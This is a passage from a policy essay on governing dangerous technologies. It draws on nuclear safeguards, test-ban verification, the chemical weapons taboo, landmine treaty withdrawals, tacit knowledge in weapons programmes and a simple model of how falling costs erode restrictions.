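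The gap is smaller than it looks, because Kennedy was describing what might happen. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces Kennedy's figures to a secret study by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. In an estimate that June, the intelligence agencies named eight countries that could afford to build nuclear weapons within a decade, but they believed that only China had started and expected only Israel to follow in the next few years.

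| Country | Estimated time to a first test, in 1963 | Nuclear-armed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years after a decision | No |
| Israel | 2–3 years after a decision | Yes |
| Sweden | 2–3 years after a decision | No |
| West Germany | 4–5 years after a decision | No |
| India | 4–5 years after a decision | Yes |
| Italy | 5–6 years after a decision | No |
| Japan | 5–6 years after a decision | No |
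| China | Possibly as early as 1964 | Yes |

Technical ability was a poor predictor of which countries would build a bomb. Canada could have built one soonest but never did, and the list omits Pakistan and North Korea, which both later built bombs. The agencies had expected political and military considerations to probably matter more than differences in wealth and skill.

They also thought materials were becoming less of an obstacle. Natural uranium, once scarce and tightly controlled, had become much easier to obtain, and states without nuclear weapons already had more than a hundred reactors operating or under construction. A country with an adequate industrial base could reach its first test for $140–180 million. If scarce inputs had been the main restraint, nuclear weapons should have spread faster after 1963. Their slow spread is evidence that something else also limited it.

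The improvement may have had causes other than the treaty. American analysts who reexamined the problem in 1985 concluded that the outlook had improved mainly because governments in the developing world had weaker incentives to seek the bomb than people had once thought. Lavoy adds that the nuclear power industry had lost much of its appeal, and that the superpowers had jointly made the nonproliferation system a strong force. On this account, institutions and a lack of demand both contributed.

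American policy had also changed. Miller (2015) argues that China's 1964 test strengthened Washington's nonproliferation policy by making it fear a chain of imitators. In the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, an official committee thought a major American effort had some promise of halting or slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Yet the treaty that followed relied heavily on the two strongest powers wanting the same thing. That makes it harder to treat the institution as an independent cause, but it is still useful, since even superpowers need inspectors to find out what other countries are doing.

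South Africa's history shows why the count of nine nuclear-armed states should be interpreted cautiously. South Africa began a crash programme in 1973, built six nuclear weapons, and had ended the programme by 1989 and dismantled the weapons. Its scientists still knew how to make a bomb, but the government had decided to disarm, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after making that decision.

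### Safeguards before and after Iraq

The IAEA's procedures are the clearest evidence that rules can change how controllable a technology is. Until 1991 its inspectors examined one declared facility at a time, checking that nobody had diverted material from it or secretly produced more there. They did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country, and the usual view was that the agency had no legal authority to do so.

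Iraq showed how serious this gap was. It belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, as the Washington Institute notes, appeared to be meeting all its obligations. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council put the IAEA in charge of verifying that Iraq dismantled its nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors found how extensive that programme was.

According to Mayhew (2023), the IAEA's staff proposed the first reforms in October 1991. They wanted to reaffirm the agency's right to make special inspections, which go beyond the routine ones, and to require states to hand over the designs of new facilities earlier. The agency's governing board approved revised versions of both proposals in February 1992, only ten months after the UN resolution.

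North Korea soon tested the agency's right to special inspections. Inspectors had trouble verifying the country's first declaration of its nuclear material, and in 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the treaty. The agency then began a wider reform called Programme 93+2. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, the reform was meant to detect undeclared activities as well as diversion of nuclear material from declared plants. The agency could introduce some measures under its existing powers, but others needed a new legal agreement.

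The result was the model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997 after negotiations involving some 70 member states, according to the IAEA. States that accept it give inspectors more information and access to more places. The physics of uranium had not changed since 1991, but inspectors in those states had a better chance of finding a secret programme.

This is strong evidence that institutions affect detection, but weaker evidence that they prevent bombs, because acceptance of the protocol is voluntary and a government with nothing to hide has the least reason to refuse it. The reform also came after inspectors in Iraq found what ordinary safeguards had missed. They could search so thoroughly because Iraq had just lost a war.

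Monitoring can deteriorate faster than it improves. Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and four Western governments were still demanding access in November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Before the strikes, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb.

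In September 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant. The UN nuclear watchdog says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Uranium is still an excludable input that inspectors could weigh and count if they had access to it.

### Seven inspections or three

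Even when governments grant access, they have to agree on how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. In a speech reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), Kennedy said he hoped such a ban would help limit the further spread of nuclear weapons. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviets offered three.

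Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed intrusive inspections.

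Science could not settle the matter, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that instruments record 70 ambiguous tremors a year, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections a year would have a 4 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. If a government tested secretly once a year for five years, the chances of catching it at least once would be about 20 and 41 per cent. Inspectors would do better in practice because they could pick the most suspicious tremors. But no seismologist can say whether a 20 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter a government, since that depends on what the government stands to gain and lose.

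Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification whose work Daley summarises, concludes that the ability to monitor does not by itself determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, and political actors choose within it. One dispute concerned "decoupling", in which a cheat would explode a bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and insisted that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be.

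This is a good argument against treating verifiability as a fixed property of a technology. Two governments with identical instruments can reach opposite conclusions, and one government can change its conclusion after an election. But the argument has a limit, because better technology reduces the uncertainty that politicians have to argue about. If instruments had been able to identify every underground test from abroad, the dispute over whether to allow seven inspections or three would have been pointless.

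Institutions can help scientists create a common technical standard before governments agree on a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that diplomats later built into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

### Price on the chemical weapons taboo

In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Price, 1995), the political scientist Richard Price asks why chemical weapons, among so many new weapons, carry such a strong moral stigma. He looks for the answer in how people came to interpret these weapons. His method, genealogy, traces how a moral rule developed through particular events, including accidents and struggles for power, instead of assuming that the rule follows naturally from the object it condemns.

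Destructive power probably doesn't explain the taboo against chemical weapons. Sarin was the least destructive weapon in the Office of Technology Assessment's comparison of attacks, and conventional bombing has killed far more civilians than gas. The horror of suffocation doesn't seem to explain the taboo either, because burning to death is also horrible and no comparable taboo has developed against high explosives.

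In 1899, before gas was an important weapon, governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Armies still used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but the ban meant that gas already had a questionable legal status when people argued about it afterwards. An American Legion article (2013) attributes the later taboo to successful moral campaigning, the legal prohibitions this produced, a growing tradition of not using the weapons, some lucky timing and power politics.

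These causes reinforced one another. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a radio interview, Price says that people never got used to images of civilians choking on gas as they did to images of civilians killed by bombing. The longer states had chemical weapons without using them, the more people believed that nobody should use them. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* summarises Price's view that persistent legal bans made it increasingly unacceptable to debate whether gas was really less humane than other weapons.

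The taboo was also linked to ideas about which nations were "civilised", and it protected some people much less than others. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, although it had joined the Geneva Protocol.

Price takes secrecy and denial as signs that the taboo against chemical weapons matters. After the large chemical attack in Syria in 2013, Price (2013) argued that the episode was strengthening the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility, the public outcry was widespread and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. This was too hopeful about Syria, since OPCW investigators later attributed further chemical attacks to its air force. The theory also risks becoming impossible to refute if both restraint and violations count as evidence that the taboo works. A better test is whether violators face consequences or change their behaviour. The Syrian case is mixed on that test,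 because Syria gave up a large declared stockpile but continued to use chemical weapons.

The strongest rival explanation is that armies have little use for gas, because wind can blow it back, masks protect trained soldiers, and the enemy can retaliate in kind. That may explain why generals didn't fight hard to keep it, but it doesn't explain why governments stigmatised gas rather than just abandoning it, as they did other disappointing weapons. Price's argument is convincing about the meaning people attach to chemical weapons, but less conclusive about how many attacks that meaning has prevented.

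### Mines and blinding lasers

An anti-personnel mine usually kills or maims one person, or a few at most. It is cheap, easy to hide and simple enough for rebel groups to make themselves. It lacks the destructive power that might frighten governments into an agreement, and it needs no scarce ingredient that someone could guard. Yet the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits its members from using, making, storing or transferring these mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 member states, 94 of which have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines.

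The stigma against mines also affected the United States, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and argued that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. For years it made no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country to clear them, according to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

This restraint has weakened. The United States supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lifts the geographic limits on their use. In the summer of 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that they cited the security situation in their region. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) explains that a withdrawal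 takes effect after six months, unless the country is at war by then. All five have now left.

Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, about a quarter as many as the treaty's members have destroyed in total. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

Ukraine, which is still a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected the announcement. Ukraine has since produced and used mines, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped ones, so the technology has changed somewhat. But the five states that left did so because they feared Russia, and an ordinary buried mine was no harder to control in 2025 than in 1997.

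The withdrawals support the institutional thesis by showing that governability can fall while the technology stays much the same. But they also weaken it, because some members left as soon as they thought they needed the weapon, which suggests that the treaty had restrained them only while compliance required little sacrifice.

The Ottawa Convention did have one lasting effect. Finland had destroyed its stockpile, and its Ministry for Foreign Affairs says in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that only withdrawal made it possible to begin planning for new mines. Finland will have to wait years for mines that a government that had never joined could have laid in the first month of a crisis. That delay is a real restraint, even if Finland's leaders never felt any moral objection to mines.

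The casualty figures are a poor measure of whether treaty members obey the rules today. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. But Myanmar and Syria had the most casualties, and neither belongs to the treaty. Many of the Syrian victims were returning to land where mines had been lying for years.

Blinding lasers are an even clearer example of a weapon with modest destructive power, because they maim without killing. In 1995, before any army had come to rely on them, states adopted a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol does not cover blindness caused incidentally by the lawful use of other lasers, such as those that measure the distance to a target.

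The ban on blinding laser weapons disproves the idea that only terrible destruction can bring governments to agree. It is much weaker evidence for the power of institutions. The ban has no inspectorate, and much depends on what a weapon's designer intended. Governments also gave up a weapon that few of them had come to want, and they could keep all the military lasers they valued.

### How an insecticide became a nerve agent

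Institutions can also make a technology more dangerous. In the early 1950s, the British firm ICI developed an insecticide called Amiton, which turned out to be extremely poisonous to people. Government scientists' work on it led to the V-series of nerve agents, which includes VX.

Caitriona McLeish and Brian Balmer tell the story in Tucker's 2012 book. Moodie's Arms Control Association review quotes the conclusion that the transfer required "the active intervention of a socioscientific network" of people in government and private firms. These people had to notice the compound's military potential, pass on samples and results, and do further research. McLeish and Balmer's case counts against the determinist view that a dual-use technology will inevitably be put to hostile use.

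If misuse takes organised work, governments can intervene at each step. They can regulate what companies must report about very toxic compounds, who may fund military research on them, and what work scientists consider acceptable. The Chemical Weapons Convention now lists Amiton as a controlled chemical. Governments can also use their contacts with industry, which once helped to make a weapon, to help prevent weapons development.

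Chemistry also mattered in this case. Amiton was already close to being a weapon when it left the laboratory, and the people involved carried out the remaining steps. If a technology needed fewer steps, one person might be able to misuse it alone, and there would be fewer opportunities to stop the misuse. The importance of institutions therefore depends on how much organised effort the technology requires.

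Government policy can also increase access to dangerous materials without anyone intending harm. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The government responded by requiring laboratories that held certain dangerous germs to register, and by checking the backgrounds of their staff. It also paid for much more research on defences against those germs, which increased access to them.

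Harris describes the result in *Managing the Benefits and Risks of Nuclear, Biological, and Information Technologies* (Rosner, Acton and colleagues, 2016). The number of high-containment laboratories grew from about 400 to an estimated 1,500, and by 2014 about 11,000 people had approval to work with the listed germs. Harris thinks the second policy undercut the first. Anthrax was as easy to grow as before, but many more people could get it legally.

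### Objections from the technology itself

Nuclear inspections may have succeeded because nuclear technology is unusually easy to inspect. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist who spoke at the same meeting as Harris, said that the system could be effective largely because of specific characteristics of the technology. Inspectors have only a few materials to count. Nuclear technology depends on governments, so rules for governments cover most of what matters. It has also spread surprisingly little, which helps export controls work.

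The most damaging objection to the ambitious version of the thesis is that the nuclear record cannot show that a well-designed institution would work equally well for any technology. If the IAEA had received the same budget and legal powers to inspect biological laboratories, it would probably have achieved much less.

But Acton also describes a difference in control that the technology cannot explain, since the same plutonium and uranium are involved in both cases. The system for stopping states from acquiring nuclear weapons is almost universal, legally binding and verified, while the system for keeping nuclear material away from terrorists is a patchwork of mostly non-binding agreements with no verification. Physical features made strict control possible in both cases, but governments built it only to stop states from acquiring weapons.

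Acton gives a smaller example from the United States. In 2009 GE Hitachi applied for a licence to build a laser enrichment plant, and other countries might have copied the technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered only whether the company could protect classified information, and Congress and the executive branch left the matter to the commission. As a result, nobody in the government weighed the plant's benefits against the risk of spreading the technology, although earlier administrations had made such assessments. GE Hitachi got its licence, and Acton expected that the plant would not be built for commercial reasons, rather than because of policy.

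The political theorist Langdon Winner raises a different difficulty in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, where he argues that some technologies require particular political arrangements. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any society that has one needs a centralised, hierarchical chain of command to control it. On this account, the institutions around the bomb are a consequence of its destructive power rather than a separate cause of its governability.

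Winner is surely right that no government would let every army captain decide when to launch a nuclear missile. But his argument explains control within a state much better than agreement between states. Countries kept nuclear weapons under strict military command for more than twenty years before the nuclear treaty, and this did nothing to stop other countries from building their own. Governments can also fail to create the institutions needed to keep a technology safe, as the weak international rules against nuclear terrorism show.

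### North Korea

North Korea built a nuclear bomb even though it had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had inspectors in the country. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more (*Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*, The Korea Herald, 2026). Rosner calls international sanctions a pronounced failure.

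IAEA inspectors noticed in 1992 that North Korea's nuclear declaration did not add up, more than a decade before its first test, so monitoring was not the main problem. Governments knew enough to act, but they could not find a punishment or an offer that was acceptable to them and would change the regime's mind. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2005) show that American analysts had expected something like this in the early years of the nuclear age. They thought agreements could restrain national programmes but could not stop a determined government from starting one.

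A single failure among so many members is compatible with the modest version of the thesis, but it shows that the five mechanisms are not interchangeable, because good monitoring cannot make up for weak enforcement. Acton thought the lack of political will to respond to violations was perhaps the most serious problem facing the system. Its members are also finding it harder to agree. Their 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a final document, according to a report in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, *핵전력 증강 속도 내는 북·중…군비통제 실패에 '경쟁' 가속화* (2026).

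### Telling cause from selection

The objection to nearly all these cases is that states restrict the weapons they value least. A treaty can then have an excellent record without having changed anything. Suppose 90 of 100 states have no interest in a weapon and sign a ban. The other ten want it and stay out, and five of them build it. None of the members has the weapon, compared with half of the non-members, but every state has acted as it would have without the treaty.

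The useful comparison for this problem is between states that wanted the weapon about equally but faced different rules. Counting violations or comparing members with non-members cannot solve it. Nobody can directly measure how much a state wanted the weapon, but several kinds of evidence would help.

One source of evidence is the record of decisions inside governments. In 1963 the American intelligence agencies predicted that an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons would inhibit even some states that did not sign it, and would strengthen existing domestic opposition to the bomb. Historians can check this prediction against the papers of countries such as Sweden, which was two or three years from a test. If those papers showed that officials who favoured a bomb lost the argument because of the coming treaty, that would be evidence that the treaty influenced the decision. If they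 had already lost it on grounds of cost, the treaty would deserve less credit.

Rule changes that originate outside a country are also informative. The IAEA's reforms followed a discovery in Iraq that was unrelated to how much Sweden or Brazil wanted a bomb. Researchers could compare a country's behaviour before and after it accepted stronger inspections, and look for activities it stopped or declared as a result. They would still have to explain why some countries accepted the inspections sooner than others.

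The best test of a weapons treaty comes when the weapon suddenly becomes more valuable. If treaties only record what states already want, members should leave or cheat as soon as their needs change. Finland left the mine treaty when it felt more threatened by Russia, but Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. This comparison proves little, because Norway's border with Russia differs in length from Finland's and the countries differ in many other ways. But the treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, and many of them have dangerous neighbours. Researchers could rank those members by how much the threat to them has grown since 2022, and see how many of those facing a greater threat still comply with the treaty.

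## How the spread of knowledge and falling costs change control

Finland has left the Mine Ban Treaty and plans to start making mines in 2028. A government that left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could need much longer to build a bomb, because it might have to learn how. Treaties influence whether states want a weapon, but the spread of the necessary skills partly determines how quickly a state can build one if it changes its mind.

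### From invention to effective use

A technology goes through several stages before it changes anything. Someone has to invent it. Other people then need access to the information, materials and equipment. An army, company or terrorist group has to adopt it, which means committing money and people to it, and then use it effectively.

An actor can be the first to invent a technology but slower than others to use it well. Chyba recounts that the British navy introduced the aircraft carrier in 1917 but long treated it as a scout for its battleships. The Japanese and American navies recognised that carriers could change the nature of sea power, and built and used them accordingly.

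Governments can try to control a technology at each stage:

| Stage | What control can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Keep research secret or steer it away from harmful designs | Wartime secrecy about the atomic bomb |
| Access | Deny materials, equipment or information | Export controls on enrichment equipment |
| Adoption | Make the technology less attractive | American protection of West Germany |
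| Effective use | Prevent testing, interrupt work or prepare defences | Nuclear test bans, vaccines |

Later controls can still be useful after an early one fails. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test, but the Soviet Union still needed another four years to explode a copy.

### The Collingridge dilemma

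In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is difficult to control a technology by acting early. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Control becomes harder partly because people adjust their lives and businesses to the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. Collingridge also blamed experts who defend the technology they know, and competition, which can lead rivals to improve the same design instead of looking for alternatives.

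The atomic bomb does not fit the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Its main effect was obvious by August 1945, when only one country had it, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Blinding lasers fit the second half better, since states banned them early, but the harm from a weapon designed to blind people is unusually easy to foresee. Collingridge's argument applies best to technologies with many uses, whose worst effects may be unintended and hard to see.

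People can also miss a new technology's dangers because they don't look for them. In March 2022, researchers at an American drug company reported that software they had built to avoid toxic molecules could search for them instead. In under six hours, it had proposed 40,000 molecules that were likely to be lethal. The researchers had worked on such models for years, but wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". They considered it only because a security conference invited them to speak. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes this lapse to a system that neither trains scientists to think about misuse nor rewards them for doing so. American policy since 1985 has also exempted fundamental research from security oversight unless it is classified. Better institutions could therefore have revealed this danger earlier, although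 they could not reveal every danger in advance.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he wanted societies to prefer technologies with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistake. If nobody can estimate that cost, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice is wrong. A system of many small units is easier to change than a few large plants that need specialised infrastructure. His warning signs were long lead times, large units and heavy capital investment, and his examples included nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

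This advice conflicts with the bottleneck argument. Large, expensive plants are hard for their owners to give up, but they are easy for outsiders to find and inspect, which is why enriched uranium is so useful to arms controllers. A society can abandon small, cheap units with little loss, but inspectors may never find them. A technology that is easy to keep from other countries can therefore still be hard to abandon at home.

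Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge but note that he did not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. Collingridge's dilemma also has no timetable. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) connects it with the "pacing problem", technology's tendency to change faster than the law. Chyba asks whether a technology is advancing too fast for states to negotiate rules. How much time states have depends on how quickly other people can learn to use the technology.

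### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

Some know-how is hard to put into words. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't teach someone else to do it through written instructions. The chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can write down, store and copy.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They conclude that if weapons design stopped and the designers died without training successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb. Governments could still build one, but only by repeating something like the original invention.

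Much of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. MacKenzie (1996) reports in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, that the physicist Eugene Wigner warned a colleague against joining, saying a bomb would be easy to design once there was enough plutonium. The first staffing plan, from the autumn of 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had also taken on purifying plutonium, but also because many engineering problems had turned out to be much harder than the physicists expected.

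The Soviet copy of the American bomb took slightly longer to build than the original, despite Fuchs's description and Stalin's support. Missing skills cannot explain all of the delay, because the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war. Iraq was good at buying equipment but short of skilled people, and it still had no bomb in 1991, after more than a decade of work. Its failure is also hard to attribute to missing skills alone, because an Israeli air raid put its reactor out of action in 1981.

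Better evidence comes from the second weapons laboratory that the US government set up in 1952, at Livermore in California. Its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, as well as money and nuclear material, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion did not knock down the tower that held the device. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes the failures to inexperience, but he adds that the designers were trying unfamiliar materials and methods. The failures show that documents weren't enough to produce a working new design, but they are weaker evidence of how hard it would have been to copy an old one.

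MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that computer simulations could not replace human judgement. Dennis writes that a national laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with this judgement.

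The two sociologists give three reasons not to exaggerate their conclusion:

- everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not;
- civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work teach some of the same skills;
- a group that wanted only a crude device might not need everything that national programmes learned.

In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. They produced a design, which is strong evidence against relying on secrecy about basic designs. But they did not have to obtain the material or build the weapon, so the experiment did not test most of the practical skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe.

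Mackenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without necessarily stopping them. Dennis agrees that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but will probably make it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure. Delay is useful if somebody is monitoring the programme, and in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Mackenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence could monitor South Africa's in reasonable detail, even though it was small and covert.

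The need for a particular skill can disappear. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories with an unusually gifted technician. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a standard machine, and a laboratory now needs only someone trained to operate it. This history is a reason not to rely on tacit knowledge as a permanent barrier.

### Organisation in biological weapons programmes

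Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, thinks people have exaggerated how much new tools help would-be attackers. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she says that since the 1980s people have expected each major innovation to make expertise unnecessary. She argues that the main obstacle for programmes was usually organisation, since they had to bring together people with different skills, keep them together and help them learn from one another.

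Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. One institute designed it and sent extensive instructions to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff could not make it work. Scientists from the institute eventually had to work beside them. The plant took five years to achieve production, and the finished weapon differed from the institute's design.

Besides individual skill, the example involves what Ouagrham-Gormley calls "communal" knowledge, which a team develops together and no member has in full. If the team breaks up, each person keeps some expertise, but much of the shared knowledge disappears. Management also affects whether people share what they have learned.

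Covert programmes limit contact between their staff to avoid detection, but staff need that contact to solve problems. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, finds that organisational problems held back the small programmes of South Africa and the cult Aum Shinrikyo as well as the large ones. A small group therefore does not necessarily avoid these problems by having fewer people to manage.

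She infers that controls can work without catching anyone. Export controls may lead a programme to buy poorly matched equipment from several suppliers. The threat of an inspection can make a programme stop work, move equipment or destroy documents. She therefore supports adding on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, even if inspectors don't catch violators in the act.

In the earlier example using Coe and Vaynman's formula, a secret effort had a 10 per cent chance of producing the weapon in each period, and to deter cheating, the other side had to notice a third of unsuccessful efforts. If disruption halved the chance of success to 5 per cent, the other side would need to notice only about 11 per cent of them. The numbers are invented, but under the formula, making a programme less efficient can compensate for poor detection.

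At Stepnogorsk, the Soviet government could send the original designers to the plant, which eventually succeeded. Organisational barriers are therefore a better protection against isolated groups than against a state with money, patience and access to experienced people. These barriers may also become weaker than past cases suggest if more biological skills become standard, as PCR did. According to a Nature editorial, British researchers saw biology moving in the opposite direction from nuclear weapons, where the end of testing was eroding expertise.

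Ouagrham-Gormley replies that analysts should examine the whole process instead of a single step. This is a good standard, and it applies to optimists as well. Important obstacles that remain after one new tool is introduced may not remain after several tools have improved.

### Adopting an innovation and spreading it through an economy

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to adopt a military innovation, a state or group needs enough money to buy or build the technology and the ability to make any necessary changes to recruitment, training or operations. Expensive innovations will therefore spread mainly to rich states, and innovations that disrupt existing practice will spread mainly to flexible organisations.

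Lower prices remove only the financial obstacle. The British navy could afford aircraft carriers, but its leaders had built their fleet around battleships. A cheap tactic can also be hard to adopt. Horowitz applies his theory to suicide bombing, which needs little money but can require an armed group to change how it operates.

An organisation's flexibility is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups, reasoning that older organisations are more rigid. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, argue that size would be a better measure and that age does not properly test the theory. The choice affects predictions, because a young but large group would count as flexible by age and rigid by size. Even if the critics are right, an actor that can afford a technology may still be unable to use it.

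Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, studies whole countries rather than armed forces. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gain most from general-purpose technologies are those where many ordinary engineers and workers can apply them, even if another country makes more of the important discoveries. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States was better at spreading machine-based manufacturing through its industries. Ding thinks this helps explain America's economic rise.

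If he is right, denying a rival the latest invention may do less damage than governments expect, and stealing one may bring less benefit. An invention's value depends on schools, professional training and links between universities and industry, which take years to build.

But Ding's theory is about national advantage, not how quickly a technology reaches dangerous users. A technology could take decades to make most firms more productive and still reach one determined group within a few years. The risk of an attack depends on a few unusual users rather than the many typical users who drive economic growth. This distinction matters when people extend the idea of slow diffusion to AI, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do.

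### How long a restriction lasts when costs fall

If a technology keeps getting cheaper, a restriction that depends on its high cost will eventually fail. Biotechnology is the obvious example, and its falling costs led Chyba to dismiss formal arms control.

A simple formula shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a capability costs *C* today, an actor has a fixed budget *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the capability costs *C/gᵗ*. The actor can afford it when that equals *B*, which gives:

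*t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If something costs $100 million today, the waiting times in years are:

| Actor's budget | Cost falls 3-fold a year | Cost falls 6-fold a year | Cost falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| $1 million | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| $100,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

These figures are illustrative and do not forecast any technology's costs, but they show why a restriction that only raises the price does not work for long. Doubling the price delays every actor by less than eight months if costs fall threefold a year, and by less than four months if they fall tenfold. Slowing the fall in costs is more effective. Cutting it from sixfold to threefold a year makes the actor with $100,000 wait almost two and a half years longer.

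The result changes if one part of the cost does not fall. Suppose $1 million of the original $100 million pays for a controlled material whose price stays the same. An actor with $10 million still waits only about 2.2 years for the total cost to fall within its budget, but one with $100,000 can never afford the material. Until someone finds a cheaper source or substitute, a controlled material such as enriched uranium can therefore keep a technology away from small groups while barely delaying a rich state.

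The formula leaves out skill. If costs fell tenfold a year, the actor with $100,000 could afford the technology in three years. If it then needed five years to learn how to use it, as the Stepnogorsk plant did, the total delay would be eight years. It could shorten that delay by starting to learn before it could afford the equipment.

Market prices also leave out the effects of secrecy. An actor who has to hide may pay more, buy unsuitable equipment or avoid hiring the best people. Secrecy may also keep governments from knowing how cheap a rival has made a technology.

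Defences may also get cheaper. Cheaper biotechnology could help an attacker, but it could also help laboratories detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine. The formula estimates when someone can afford a capability, so it is a poor guide to harm if the target will be much better protected by then.

An actor who can afford a technology may not want it. Most of the countries that American intelligence agencies thought in 1963 could afford a nuclear bomb never built one.

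Even with these omissions, the falling-cost argument is strong against any plan that relies on price alone. It is weaker against controls on materials, skilled people or testing, because those may not get cheaper or easier to obtain. For AI, people can compare the formula with measured costs and with the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

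### What determines the speed of diffusion

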